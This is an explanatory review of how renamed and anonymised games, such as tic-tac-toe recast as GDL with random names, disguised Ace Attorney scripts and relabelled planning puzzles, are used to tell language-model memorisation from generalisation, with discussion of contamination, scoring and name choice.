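# Renamed and anonymised games as tests of generalisation in language models

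## Why a familiar game is a poor test of reasoning

In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, one with X and the other with O. The first to fill a row, column or diagonal wins, and if neither player makes a mistake the game is a draw. Researchers use tic-tac-toe, chess, Connect Four and many less famous games to test the reasoning of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Games suit this purpose because the rules determine who has won, and an ordinary computer program can often check whether a move was good.

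A model can play tic-tac-toe well either by working out from the rules where the next mark should go or by recalling what people have written about the game, including perhaps thousands of games recorded move by move. Evaluators use renamed and anonymised games to try to tell which it is doing. They take a known game, rename it and its pieces or rewrite it to look like another game, and compare the model's scores on the disguised and original versions.

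A program can play tic-tac-toe from memory, because the game has only 765 positions if rotations and reflections of a board are counted as one. *Nemobot Games* (2026), a paper on building game-playing agents, uses it as the ideal example of a "dictionary-based" game, in which a program looks up a stored solution for every position and never has to reason. A good score therefore reveals little about how a model got it. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all play the game almost perfectly, which either careful reasoning or a good memory could explain.

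Mistakes are hardly more informative. In the same experiments, the small model GPT-5 nano chose a wrong move about 12% of the time when one was possible. As Rada and Lisý point out, such errors might come from faulty reasoning or from imperfect recall of familiar positions. The results from Connect Four, a much larger game, are also ambiguous. The three strong models each lost all ten of their games against a search program that picks its moves by playing out thousands of random continuations. A model would produce this pattern if it had memorised the small game but not the large one, or if it reasoned soundly but looked only a few moves ahead.

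### What a language model has read

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, adjusting it slightly after each prediction. Later they train it on worked examples and on tasks where a checking program rewards success. Most of the model's knowledge comes from the first stage, and for a few models anyone can inspect the data used in it. The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the training data along with *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six models. Four of the six learned from 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them written by other language models. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), Wikipedia, Stack Exchange (a question-and-answer site) and large stores of program code. The listed contents of one released dataset include games.

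Commercial developers publish much less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 gives a total of more than ten trillion tokens and names Common Crawl, the code-sharing site GitHub, reference sites and printed texts among the sources. This is not enough to work out how many chess games the training data contained. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) is more specific about GPT-4, whose training data included chess games written as lists of moves. Only games between players rated 1800 or higher, the level of a strong club player, were included.

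Contamination is the presence of a test, or of material that gives away its answers, in a model's training data. The simplest case is an exact copy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an example in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers gave the model a few solved examples and one question from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and let it keep writing after it had answered. It went on to reproduce the next problems in order, with the official solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of the HumanEval problems. When the researchers marked every leaked problem wrong, the model's score fell from 100 to 3.66. That drop overstates what memory contributed, since the model could perhaps have solved some of the leaked problems unaided, but it shows that even a perfect score can be weak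 evidence of ability.

Exact copies are also the easiest to catch. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also counts paraphrases, translations, teaching materials and written-up solutions as contamination, and these slip through the usual filters. The K2 Team searched its data for passages that share a run of eight tokens with a test question and removed more than 88,000 documents, but acknowledged that the search would miss any paraphrased or translated question.

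Filtering the training data does not solve this problem for a famous game, because there is often no list of test questions to search for. The test is the game itself, and the answers appear in ordinary writing about how to play it, such as encyclopedia articles, beginners' guides, forum arguments about openings and programming exercises. A developer who wanted a model ignorant of chess would have to remove all of that, and few users would want such a model.

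### What there is to remember about a game

In research on language models, memorisation means answering by recalling material seen in training, whether an exact passage or a known strategy for a known game. Generalisation means answering correctly where recall of the particular game or position cannot supply the answer. Separating the things a model might remember about a game helps identify what an evaluator has to remove to test for generalisation.

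Training data links a familiar game's name to its rules, so a model that reads the word "chess" does not need the rules that follow. The data also includes particular positions with the moves that strong players chose in them, and general strategies, such as taking a winning square in tic-tac-toe if there is one and otherwise blocking the opponent. It can also include program code. In *Boardwalk*, Becker, de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) asked models to program twelve board games from written rules, and thought the training data probably already contained finished programs for the popular ones, such as checkers and Reversi. A model could then pass by reproducing an old program without understanding the rules it was given.

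Many evaluators have relied on new positions to stop models from answering from memory. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), a test built from video games, argues that Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse) can reach so many different positions that the overlap with training data must be negligible. This is convincing for positions, but a model may still remember other things about the game. A model that has never seen a particular Sokoban level may well have read that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there for good, which applies to every level. It also knows the rules from the game's name, and may have seen the game's code many times. Tic-tac-toe has only 765 positions, too few for any to be new, so evaluators cannot use this method there.

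When a game does follow a fixed script, recall of the text matters a great deal. The same benchmark includes Ace Attorney, a courtroom detective game whose dialogue fans have transcribed and posted online. Models whose output more closely resembled the transcripts tended to score higher. This correlation disappeared after the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason explicitly. Because they made all three changes together, the result does not show how much the names alone contributed.

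### The game beneath the names

Disguising a game makes sense only if its names are not part of the game. In general game playing, a branch of AI research on programs that can play any game from its rules, a program receives the rules in a logical language and must work out how to play. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) used this language to test language models in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. A game description in the language specifies the starting position, the moves each player may make, the position that results from them, and the conditions under which the game ends. Apart from a few reserved words, the names in a description can be chosen freely. Anything that does not follow from the written rules counts as false, so a piece called "rook" can move only as those rules allow, even if rooks move differently in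 chess.

In symbols, a game has a set of positions, one of which is the start. L(s) is the list of legal moves in position s, N(s, m) is the position that follows when a player makes move m, and E(s) settles whether the game is over and who has won. Now give every position s a new label f(s) and every move m a new label g(m), one for one, and rewrite the rules to match:

- g(m) is legal in f(s) exactly when m is legal in s;
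- playing g(m) in f(s) leads to f(N(s, m));
- f(s) ends the game, with a given winner, exactly when s does.

In any game that must finish, the best move in the original is still the best move after relabelling. Working backwards from the end shows why. Finished positions keep their results. A position one move from the end offers the same choices, leading to the same results, so its value under best play is unchanged. The same then holds two moves from the end, and so on back to the start. Relabelling changes the names, symbols, notation and story used to present the game.

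The method assumes that a player who uses only the rules should play equally well whatever the game's names or the look of its board. Rada and Lisý expect a model that reasons about the current position to be "largely unaffected" by a new surface form, and one that relies on remembered positions or strategies tied to the old form to play noticeably worse.

However, the proof covers only the game's moves, not how a player chooses them. Świechowski and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a rook's move from what it has read about chess instead of consulting the rules. Calling the rook a "chair" removes that shortcut, but it also means that a model that does follow the rules must remember that chairs move in straight lines. It can lose track of this even if it never relied on memorised chess. Experiments are needed to show whether renaming harms a rule-following model's performance.

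### Four ways to make a game less familiar

Evaluators have four main ways to make a game less familiar, and each leaves a model something different to draw on.

| Method | Example | What memory could still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the game and its pieces | Tic-tac-toe becomes "Peridot", with pieces A and V | Everything, if the model recognises the game from its rules |
| Rewrite it as an equivalent game | Players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and three that sum to 15 win | Everything, once the model has matched the numbers to the squares |
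| Change the rules | Tic-tac-toe on two grids that share a column | General strategies, though some old habits may now mislead |
| Choose or invent a game that few people have described | Unashogi, an obscure board game, or a new game with stickers on two joined cubes | Strategies from related games |

The first two only disguise the game. The underlying game and its best moves stay the same, so a difference between a model's scores on the original and disguised versions cannot come from one being harder to win. Their weakness is that the model may still recognise the game.

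Changing the rules or using an unfamiliar game makes recognition less useful, but it also changes the problem to be solved. The two-grid game and the cube game in the table come from *TTT-Bench*, for which Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted games with no published literature because well-documented games carry a high risk of contamination. A player wins the two-grid game with three in a line on either grid, and the cube game with four stickers on the same face. A model may score lower on the cube game than on the ordinary grid because it can no longer rely on memory, or because cubes are harder to picture from text. Models trained since June 2025, when Mishra and colleagues published the rules, may also have read them.

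The same ambiguity occurs outside games. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment in which researchers had made small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The paper treats the drops as a sign that the models were fitted too closely to the original tasks. That is plausible, especially as the changes were small, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder.

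### Between memory and reasoning

Many answers come from both memory and reasoning, as the questions in *TTT-Bench* show. Each asks for the next move, and the right answer always wins at once, blocks an immediate loss, or creates a fork, meaning two threats that the opponent cannot both stop. Those are also the first three steps of the standard recipe for perfect tic-tac-toe, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used in a program in 1972. A model that solves a puzzle on the joined cubes by looking for a fork is applying a remembered strategy, but it must still use reasoning to find the fork, because nobody had written about that board.

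In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) use three groups of chess positions. The first contains opening positions that thousands of players have reached and studied. The second contains boards with pieces scattered at random, where known plans should be of little use. The third falls between these two, with positions that are missing from a large database of master games but still have much of the structure of ordinary chess. The researchers expect a model to adapt what it knows from similar positions to this third group, which takes some memorisation and some generalisation.

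Their definitions treat accuracy on material like the training data as a measure of memorisation, and accuracy on unlike material as a measure of generalisation. This risks mistaking generalisation for memorisation. For example, a conventional chess engine that calculated every move afresh would do very well on the famous openings without relying on memory. A high score on a familiar game is therefore compatible with memorisation, generalisation or any mix of the two. To find out how much a model relies on each, an evaluator has to vary the familiarity of the game while holding its difficulty as steady as possible. Renaming is the natural place to start because it changes the rules least.

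## How a game is renamed and its rules put in standard form

Renaming a game takes more than a search-and-replace. An evaluator has to change every name without changing a rule, and must still be able to mark the model's answers afterwards. For a game with written rules, the work takes six steps:

1. List every name in the rules, including the game's title, the players, the pieces, the moves and any terms that the rules define for themselves.
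2. Give each name a replacement that nothing else has. The table of pairs is the name map.
3. Apply the map to everything the model will read: the rules, the position, any sample moves and the instructions for answering.
4. Leave the rule language's own keywords as they are.
5. Run both versions through a solver or simulator (a program that plays by the written rules) and confirm that they allow the same moves and lead to the same results.
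6. Translate the model's answer back with the map and score it against the correct answer for the original game.

Świechowski and colleagues wrote a program that replaces the names in a game's description and can also restore the originals. They downloaded 86 games from public collections, made three renamed copies of each, and used 35 of the games in their main experiments. In one copy the word "cell" became the numbered placeholder "term12", in another the neutral phrase "openvessel", and in the third the random string "AoinIj6". Each list of replacements is a text file with one pair of names per line. The same list applies to all 86 games, so a name that occurs in both chess and checkers has the same replacement in both.

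### A rule in Game Description Language

The games in these collections are written in Game Description Language (GDL), the logical language used in general game playing. A GDL description consists of facts and rules in brackets. Each fact begins with the name of a relation, followed by the things it relates. In tic-tac-toe, `(cell 1 2 x)` means that the square in row 1, column 2 holds an X. A blank square has `b` in place of `x`.

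The following rule defines a completed column:

```
(<= (column ?n ?x)
    (true (cell 1 ?n ?x))
    (true (cell 2 ?n ?x))
    (true (cell 3 ?n ?x)))
```

The symbol `<=` means "if". The conclusion comes right after it, and the three lines below are conditions that must all hold. A word beginning with a question mark is a variable, which can stand for anything but must stand for the same thing throughout the rule. The keyword `true` marks a fact about the current position. In English, the rule means that if the same mark fills rows 1, 2 and 3 of a column, that column is complete. When X fills column 2, the rule yields `(column 2 x)`, which other rules use to determine whether the game is over.

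An evaluator is free to rename `column` and `cell`, but not the reserved words. *Game Description*, a set of lecture slides on the language, lists ten, of which these eight do most of the work:

| Keyword | Use |
|---|---|
| `role` | Introduces a player |
| `init` | Marks a fact that holds at the start |
| `true` | Marks a fact that holds now |
| `legal` | Marks a move that a player may make |
| `does` | Marks the move that a player has chosen |
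| `next` | Marks a fact that will hold after the move |
| `terminal` | Holds when the game is over |
| `goal` | Gives a player's result, from 0 to 100 |

The slides also treat the whole numbers from 0 to 100 as part of the language, because `goal` needs them. This slightly complicates renaming. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the column rule only label rows, so an evaluator could replace them too, but a program that swapped every 1 in the file might also change a result.

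### The column rule renamed

A name map for the column rule and the marks might look like this. The new name for `cell` comes from the map published by Świechowski and colleagues, and the others are made-up strings of the same kind.

| Original | New name |
|---|---|
| `column` | `Tq7Rda` |
| `cell` | `AoinIj6` |
| `?n` | `?mK4ew` |
| `?x` | `?Bz81Hu` |
| `x` | `Jd5Kq` |
| `o` | `w0RtYe` |
| `b` | `Pn2vC` |

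With the keywords and numbers left alone, the rule becomes:

```
(<= (Tq7Rda ?mK4ew ?Bz81Hu)
    (true (AoinIj6 1 ?mK4ew ?Bz81Hu))
    (true (AoinIj6 2 ?mK4ew ?Bz81Hu))
    (true (AoinIj6 3 ?mK4ew ?Bz81Hu)))
```

The position must be renamed in the same way. If X fills column 2, the model receives `(AoinIj6 1 2 Jd5Kq)`, `(AoinIj6 2 2 Jd5Kq)` and `(AoinIj6 3 2 Jd5Kq)`. It can match these facts to the three conditions and derive `(Tq7Rda 2 Jd5Kq)`. Reversing the map turns this into `(column 2 x)`, the right answer.

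The experiments tested four models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model received the full GDL description and had to return only a list of facts or moves. Depending on the task, the model had to give the position after a move, list every legal move, follow a sequence of moves from the start, or choose its own legal moves and give the resulting position.

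Świechowski and colleagues then used a simulator to work out the correct list and scored the answers in two ways. If Y is the set of correct facts and Y′ the set the model gave, the more lenient score is

J = |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y ∪ Y′|,

the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either. A tic-tac-toe position takes ten facts, nine for the squares and one for whose turn it is. A model that gets one square wrong has nine facts in common with the correct list, and the two lists together contain eleven, so J is 9/11, or about 0.82. The stricter score gives credit only when J is exactly 1. The choice matters a great deal. When Llama 3.3 70B had to give the next position in a version of the video game Snake, under its original names, it averaged 0.94 on the lenient score and zero on the strict one.

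An answer the program cannot read scores zero on both. Renaming adds another way to lose marks, because a model that miscopies one letter of a random string produces a name that the map does not contain.

### Names missed or used twice

Replacing letters instead of whole words can easily break a game. An evaluator who changed every "x" in the tic-tac-toe file would also change the keyword `next`. The mark `x` and the variable `?x` are also different names, so they need separate entries in the map.

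Suppose the evaluator renames `cell` everywhere except in the second condition of the column rule. No fact in the renamed position begins with `cell`, so that condition can never hold and no column can ever be complete. Rows and diagonals still win. The file remains valid GDL and produces no error message. A model that follows the file correctly will report that three marks in a column do not win, and it will be marked wrong if the answer key comes from the original game.

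A variable that the renaming misses is easier to catch. If a rule's conditions contain `?Bz81Hu` but its conclusion still contains `?x`, nothing determines what `?x` stands for. GDL allows only rules that *Game Description* calls "safe", in which every variable in the conclusion also appears in a condition that is not negated. A checking program can therefore reject the faulty rule.

Giving two terms the same new name removes a distinction that the rules make. If X and O both become `Jd5Kq`, a column of X, O and X counts as complete. If `row` and `column` share a new name, play does not change, because either kind of line wins, but an answer such as `(Tq7Rda 2 Jd5Kq)` has more than one possible translation. To prevent duplicates, Świechowski and colleagues had their program generate another random string whenever it produced one already in use. They also left the labels in their result files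 unchanged, so that the program could translate a whole file back without damaging it.

No single check finds all of these mistakes. A simulator finds the ones that affect play by translating the renamed game's legal moves back and comparing them with the original's. It can visit every position in a small game, or play many random games of chess. Translating the whole renamed file back and comparing it with the original exposes collisions, even harmless ones, but not missed names, which both translations leave unchanged. A name that was missed everywhere doesn't affect play, so only a search for the old names will find it. The rules still work, but the model may recognise the game from a leftover "checkers" or "rook".

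### Tic-tac-toe as Peridot

For their Boardwalk tests, Becker and colleagues renamed games described in ordinary English. They called tic-tac-toe "Peridot" and replaced X and O with A and V. They gave the other games false titles and unusual piece names. In Peridot, the column rule would read something like "a player with three As in one column wins".

English descriptions differ from GDL mainly in leaving words such as "column", "diagonal" and "neighbouring" undefined, because they rely on readers knowing them. In GDL, a rule defines "column", so an evaluator can replace the word with a random string. A writer who renamed such words in English would have to define each of them. English renaming therefore tends to stop at the title and the pieces, which leaves more clues to the original game but makes the result read like the rules of a new board game rather than a code.

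Marking also worked differently because the models had to write Python programs for the games, so there was no list of facts to translate back. The researchers ran each of the 108 programs, checked the opening board and played at least one ordinary round by hand. This catches common faults, but a program that allowed an illegal move in some rare position could pass. Every program came from a disguised description, so the researchers cannot tell how much the disguise changed the results without a second set of programs written from the same rules with the original names.

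### One template for every game

A model could still recognise a renamed game from the way people usually write about it. An encyclopedia article on chess, for example, covers its history, common openings, the value of the pieces and the customary notation, in which "Nf3" is a knight move. A standard description omits such details by using one template for every game in the test. The template might give the board, the starting layout, the order of turns, the legal moves, their effects and the winning condition, always in that order.

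Becker and colleagues described all twelve games in one such structure. In part of the experiment, they also gave models a programming framework that divides every game in the same way. The model must supply four functions, which determine whether a move is valid, whether the game has finished, who has won and who moves next. The framework handles the display and the sequence of turns.

A common template also makes comparisons fairer. If the rules of checkers came from a polished guide and those of an obscure game from a rough translation, a model might do worse on the obscure game only because its rules were harder to follow. A game and its renamed copy should also share the template, so that the evaluator changes only the names and not the style of writing.

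The template must include the board size, the starting layout and the winning condition because a player needs all three, but these details can identify the game. A game on a three-by-three grid in which three in a line wins is still tic-tac-toe, whatever its title. Chess still has 32 pieces of six kinds on an eight-by-eight board. Removing these clues would mean rewriting the game in a different form or changing its rules.

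GDL is the extreme case of a standard description, with no prose and only a handful of fixed words. Models may still have seen games written in it, since tic-tac-toe is a common teaching example for the language. Strass (2024), in *Game Description Language*, sets out the game's starting position and legal moves for a university course, and *Game Description* gives the complete rules. A model that had learned such a file might recognise a renamed copy from its structure of nine blank squares, two players taking turns and three kinds of winning line. Świechowski and colleagues have also published their name maps, which later models may have read.

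A fixed template suits some games better than others. Boardwalk stores every board as a rectangular grid, but Nine Men's Morris is played on points joined by lines, and two neighbouring points can be several spaces apart in the grid. The researchers tried to explain this in the rules, but models still often failed to recognise such points as neighbours, and none produced a flawless version of the game. Some of that difficulty comes from the format, and models might have done better with a drawn board.

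### When the rules are unclear or incomplete

A model may give a wrong answer because the game's description is unclear. In Boardwalk, most programs for checkers ignored the rule that a player must capture when possible. In Kharebga, a traditional board game, most programs wrongly let a player capture several pieces caught between the same pair at once. In Unashogi, programs usually let a piece called the Kinshō move diagonally backwards when it should not have. Becker and colleagues say that all three errors contradicted the written rules and that at least one program got each rule right. A correct program shows that a rule could be read as intended, but other readings may also have been reasonable. Becker and colleagues accept that their wording may have been unclear, because so many programs made the same mistakes.

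The GDL game "farmers", in which players grow and trade goods, contains a clearer fault. Świechowski and colleagues noticed that it seemed to be missing two rules, which would make a player who buys or grows an item lose any goods of another type. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description had mistakes, its answer identified the omission. During the test, however, the model applied the missing rules as if they were there. The simulator followed the text exactly, so these answers counted as wrong. The instructions told the model to return only the new position, so its answers could not include an explanation.

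In the game farmers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact position 95% of the time after one move from the start, but only 30% of the time after five. The average after five moves across all 35 games was 73%. The paper does not separate errors caused by the missing rules from other errors.

In two small versions of checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's strict score was zero when it had to work out the starting position and then make one move, probably because of a quirk in the game description. The starting position lists both the black and the white squares, but the rules carry only the black squares forward, so the white ones drop out of the simulator's record after the first move. Models tended to keep them. Gemini's lenient scores were 0.51 and 0.53, about what a model would get by listing the white squares alongside the black ones. It scored 100% on the same task in full-sized checkers. In both small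 games, it also produced the next position without error when given a position and a move, so the zeros do not show that it was unable to follow a move.

The tic-tac-toe rules in *Game Description* contain a similar mistake. They end the game when any one symbol fills a line, and blank squares have a symbol too. The board starts out blank, so a simulator that followed the rules literally would end the game before anyone moved. A student who knows tic-tac-toe will hardly notice the mistake. The column rule above also applies to three blanks, but this does no harm if only lines of X or O end the game.

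Faults like these can bias a comparison between a game and its renamed copy in either direction. A model that recognises the game can fill a gap in the rules from memory. A human marker who expects the usual game will accept the result, so the familiar version scores higher. The same answer fails in a simulator that follows the faulty text, and the renamed version may then score higher because the new names do not suggest the missing rule. An evaluator can avoid both problems by running the description through a simulator, or asking someone who does not know the game to play from the text alone, and correcting the description before giving it to any model.

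### A game with its script online

Ace Attorney, the courtroom game, is harder to disguise than a board game because the player has to find contradictions between witnesses' statements and the evidence, so fan transcripts contain the answers as well as the names. To measure how much models remembered, *LMGAME-BENCH* asked 11 of them to write out the evidence list and cross-examination from each of the first two cases. It then scored how similar the results were to the real text, with identical passages scoring 1, using Sentence-BERT, a program that turns passages into lists of numbers that are similar when the passages have similar meanings.

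The scripts of the two cases scored 0.60 against each other, a rough baseline for different text from the same game. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.86 on the first case and 0.90 on the second, so it had clearly memorised a good deal of the text. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.49 and 0.73.

Across the 11 models, total similarity and game score had a correlation of 0.77. Memorisation would produce such a correlation, but stronger models might also be better at both recalling text and reasoning about evidence. Recall does not explain all of the differences in score, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 had almost the same total similarity (1.66 and 1.65) but scored 6 and 26 points respectively.

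The researchers then replaced the names of characters and items with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", and paraphrased the background and the key contradictions. The labels still show what each thing is for, because a player must be able to tell a lawyer from a piece of evidence. The new prompts also told models to forget what they knew about the game, to give a cause, evidence and effect for each action, and to judge whether they had relied on memory or reasoning.

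The published significance values imply that the results after these changes come from six models. For the six that the paper analyses separately, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.87 before the changes and 0.62 after them. Because 0.62 is not statistically significant, the paper describes the relationship as having disappeared. With only six models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual threshold. The 95% confidence interval around 0.62 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.95, so the data are consistent with no relationship and with one as strong as before. The researchers' later *LMGAME-BENCH* slides more accurately call the change a drop.

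The effect of masking on the scores is harder to establish. In the table of similarities, o3 scores 23 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 20. In the benchmark's main results, where they had extra help with perception and memory, they score 16 and 7. o4-mini's score changes in the opposite direction, from 1 to 4. The paper does not say that the two sets of runs differed only in the masking, so these differences cannot show what the masking did.

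For further evidence that the disguised game tested reasoning, the researchers had o3 grade the models' explanations. Models with better grades tended to rank higher in the disguised game, with a correlation of about 0.85. However, o3 was one of the six models compared, and a model may give better grades to explanations like its own.

For Super Mario Bros., the researchers tested visual memory instead. They shuffled the first ten frames of the opening level and asked six models to restore the order, 15 times each. The best model, o3, had an accuracy of 0.31, where random guessing gets 0.09 and a perfect answer gets 1. Models usually placed the first and last frames well but the middle frames poorly.

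Models that ordered the frames better also tended to rank higher in the game, with a correlation of about 0.71 in magnitude. Because the correlation was not statistically significant, the paper concludes that visual contamination is negligible, but six models are again too few to rule out a sizeable relationship. The test also measures memory only indirectly, because a model could order some frames by noticing how the scene moves, even in a level it had never seen. A similar test on a newly made level would show how well models can order frames from movement alone.

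A check on written descriptions of the level gives stronger support for the paper's conclusion. The researchers asked five models to describe the opening level and compared their descriptions with a fan encyclopedia's. The closest, from o3, had a similarity score of 0.75. The encyclopedia's own descriptions of the first and second levels scored higher against each other, at 0.84. None of the models reproduced the text as o3 had in Ace Attorney. Simpler knowledge, such as the fact that a block marked "?" may contain a mushroom, could still help a model play the game, but the researchers left it out because it would not help a model put frames in order.

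## How the choice of new names changes the score

A language model's score on a renamed game depends on what kind of names replace the originals, and even on which names of that kind the evaluator happens to draw. A player who worked only from the rules and never lost track of a name would score the same whichever names the evaluator chose.

### Four kinds of new name

| Kind of name | Example | Drawback |
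|---|---|---|
| Numbered placeholders | `opponent` becomes `term14` | The names look alike |
| Unrelated dictionary words | `opponent` becomes `calmcompass` | The names have meanings of their own |
| Random strings | `opponent` becomes `Uivv5E` | The names are hard to copy exactly |
| Names chosen to mislead | `column` becomes `diagonal` | The names suggest a wrong reading of the rules |

The examples in the first three rows come from the name maps of Świechowski and colleagues, and the last is made up.

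Placeholders remove the meaning of the original names, though some keep a hint of it. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a block-stacking puzzle in which "on" becomes "pred7" and "stack" becomes "act3". The prefixes still show that "pred7" is a predicate (a kind of fact) and "act3" is an action, whereas a name like "term14" doesn't show which kind of thing it refers to.

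A dictionary word used as a new name replaces the old name's meaning with its own. Świechowski and colleagues chose words from harmless subjects such as weather, furniture and landforms, but replacing "cell" with "openvessel" may still lead a model to treat the cell as a container. Random strings avoid this problem and are easy to tell apart, but a string like "Uivv5E" probably takes several tokens to write, which gives the model more chances to miscopy it.

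### Thirty-five games under four sets of names

Świechowski and colleagues tested the first three kinds on working out a game's position after the first five moves. The per-game scores come in steps of 0.05, which implies 20 trials for each game. The table gives the averages over all 35 games, with the strict score, for exactly correct positions, first and the lenient score J, also called the Jaccard index, second.

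| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Dictionary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.734 / 0.865 | 0.583 / 0.822 | 0.523 / 0.852 | 0.643 / 0.898 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.591 / 0.843 | 0.427 / 0.783 | 0.313 / 0.774 | 0.411 / 0.822 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.389 / 0.688 | 0.083 / 0.298 | 0.014 / 0.237 | 0.079 / 0.345 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.133 / 0.493 | 0.010 / 0.292 | 0.001 / 0.262 | 0.059 / 0.336 |

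The paper's description of the overall loss as mild is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose strict scores after renaming were between 71% and 88% of the original. It is less fair for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dropped to 53% of its original score with dictionary words, and it is wrong for GPT-OSS 120B. That model's lenient score halved, and its strict score fell by almost four-fifths with placeholders or random strings and by 96% with dictionary words.

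For Llama 3.3 70B, none of the differences was statistically significant, but renaming could lower its score in only eight of the 35 games. In the other 27, the model already scored zero on the strict measure under the original names. The changes in those eight games were large, with some scores rising and others falling. With random strings as names, its score for Connect Four fell from 0.95 to zero, while its score for a large version of tic-tac-toe rose from 0.55 to 1.

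Dictionary words gave the lowest strict score for every model, which fits the paper's explanation that a word's ordinary meaning misleads models when it conflicts with the rules. For the two Gemini models and GPT-OSS, the difference between dictionary words and random strings was significant at the 0.05 threshold. But two of these three results were close to the threshold, and the paper made 24 such comparisons, enough for about one to appear significant by chance.

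The paper also ranks random strings above placeholders and suggests that names like "term12" and "term13" are too easy to mix up. On the lenient score, random strings did better than placeholders for all four models. On exact positions, placeholders did slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B, and the difference was not significant for any model. The paper's explanation is plausible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

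In a different game, a fourth kind of name, single letters, worked best. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) introduces a game in which the player has to open a set of locked doors with a limited number of actions, either by collecting keys one at a time or by working out how to build a machine that produces them. Anthropic's Claude Opus played 40 games with each of three kinds of label: random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand", and single letters. With single letters, it won 26 games without inventing details or losing track of the labels. Letters are short and distinct, but there are too few of them for a game like chess, whose GDL description contains far more than 26 names.

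### Unreadable answers and longer sequences

On the lenient score, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random strings (0.898) than with the original names (0.865). The gap is probably due at least partly to answers that the marking program could not read, so it does not show that the strings helped the model understand the games. In a version of checkers where captures are compulsory, the model scored 0.75 on both the exact and lenient measures under the original names, so every answer that was not exact must have scored zero. Even a badly wrong checkers position would share some squares with the right one, which suggests that the program could not read those answers. With random strings, the model's lenient score for the same game was 0.996.

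Świechowski and colleagues mention a similar problem in another game, battlebrushes, where Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly gave badly formed answers even though it had the facts right. Because these errors lowered its scores under the original names, renaming may have hurt its performance more than the averages show. Evaluators could check this by reporting unreadable answers separately.

The effect of renaming also depends on the length of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's strict score was 0.089 lower with placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 0.181 lower after ten. Its score with the original names fell from 0.863 to 0.703 over the same range, which implies a fall from about 0.774 to 0.522 with placeholders. If each extra move reduces the chance of an exact answer by the same proportion, that proportion is about 2% with the original names and 4% with placeholders. This small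 difference per move adds up over a long sequence, so a one-move test could miss most of the effect that renaming has in a ten-move test.

### Names chosen to make models fail

Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, looked for the names that would most hurt a model's performance. They used three planning puzzles, in which a model must list the moves that lead from a starting position to a goal. In Go To Object, a character must reach a particular object on a small grid. In Unlock, the character must fetch a key and open a door. In Blocks World, stacks of blocks must be rearranged one block at a time. The puzzles were written in English, and a solver checked that each renamed version still had a solution.

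The researchers compared the original names with three kinds of replacement. The first was random English words. For the second, they prompted a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to generate deceptive names. For the third, they trained the same model to produce names that would make a stronger model fail. Each kind included 50 name maps, with five puzzles for each map. The table gives the share of Blocks World puzzles that four reasoning models from 2025 solved in one attempt.

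| Model | Original names | Random words | Deceptive names | Optimised names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

The optimised names lowered scores the most for every model, including models that had played no part in the training. For three of the four models, the deceptive names lowered scores less than random words did. This may be because a small model asked for a deceptive name tends to stay close to the original idea, so the name may still give a useful hint.

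The same kind of name had very different effects depending on the puzzle and the model. Random words reduced GPT-OSS 120B's success rate from 0.93 to 0.21 in Blocks World, but only from 0.98 to 0.94 in Go To Object. In Unlock, they reduced GPT-OSS's success rate from 0.83 to 0.80 and o4-mini's from 0.93 to 0.57.

The optimised names measure a worst case, because the small model learned to produce names that cause failure. The results show how badly a model can do on a puzzle that is still solvable, but random words are a better guide to the effect of a typical renaming. Retrying fixed some of the failures. When the researchers allowed DeepSeek-R1 up to three attempts and told it whenever a plan failed, its success rate with optimised names rose from 0.33 to 0.76 in Blocks World, but only from 0.14 to 0.27 in Unlock.

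Some maps within each kind were much harder than others. Obadinma and Zhu separated the harmful maps, which made DeepSeek-R1 fail at least four of the five puzzles, from the harmless ones, which made it fail at most one. Name length does not explain the difference. In Go To Object, names averaged 11 characters in the harmful optimised maps and 16 in the harmless ones.

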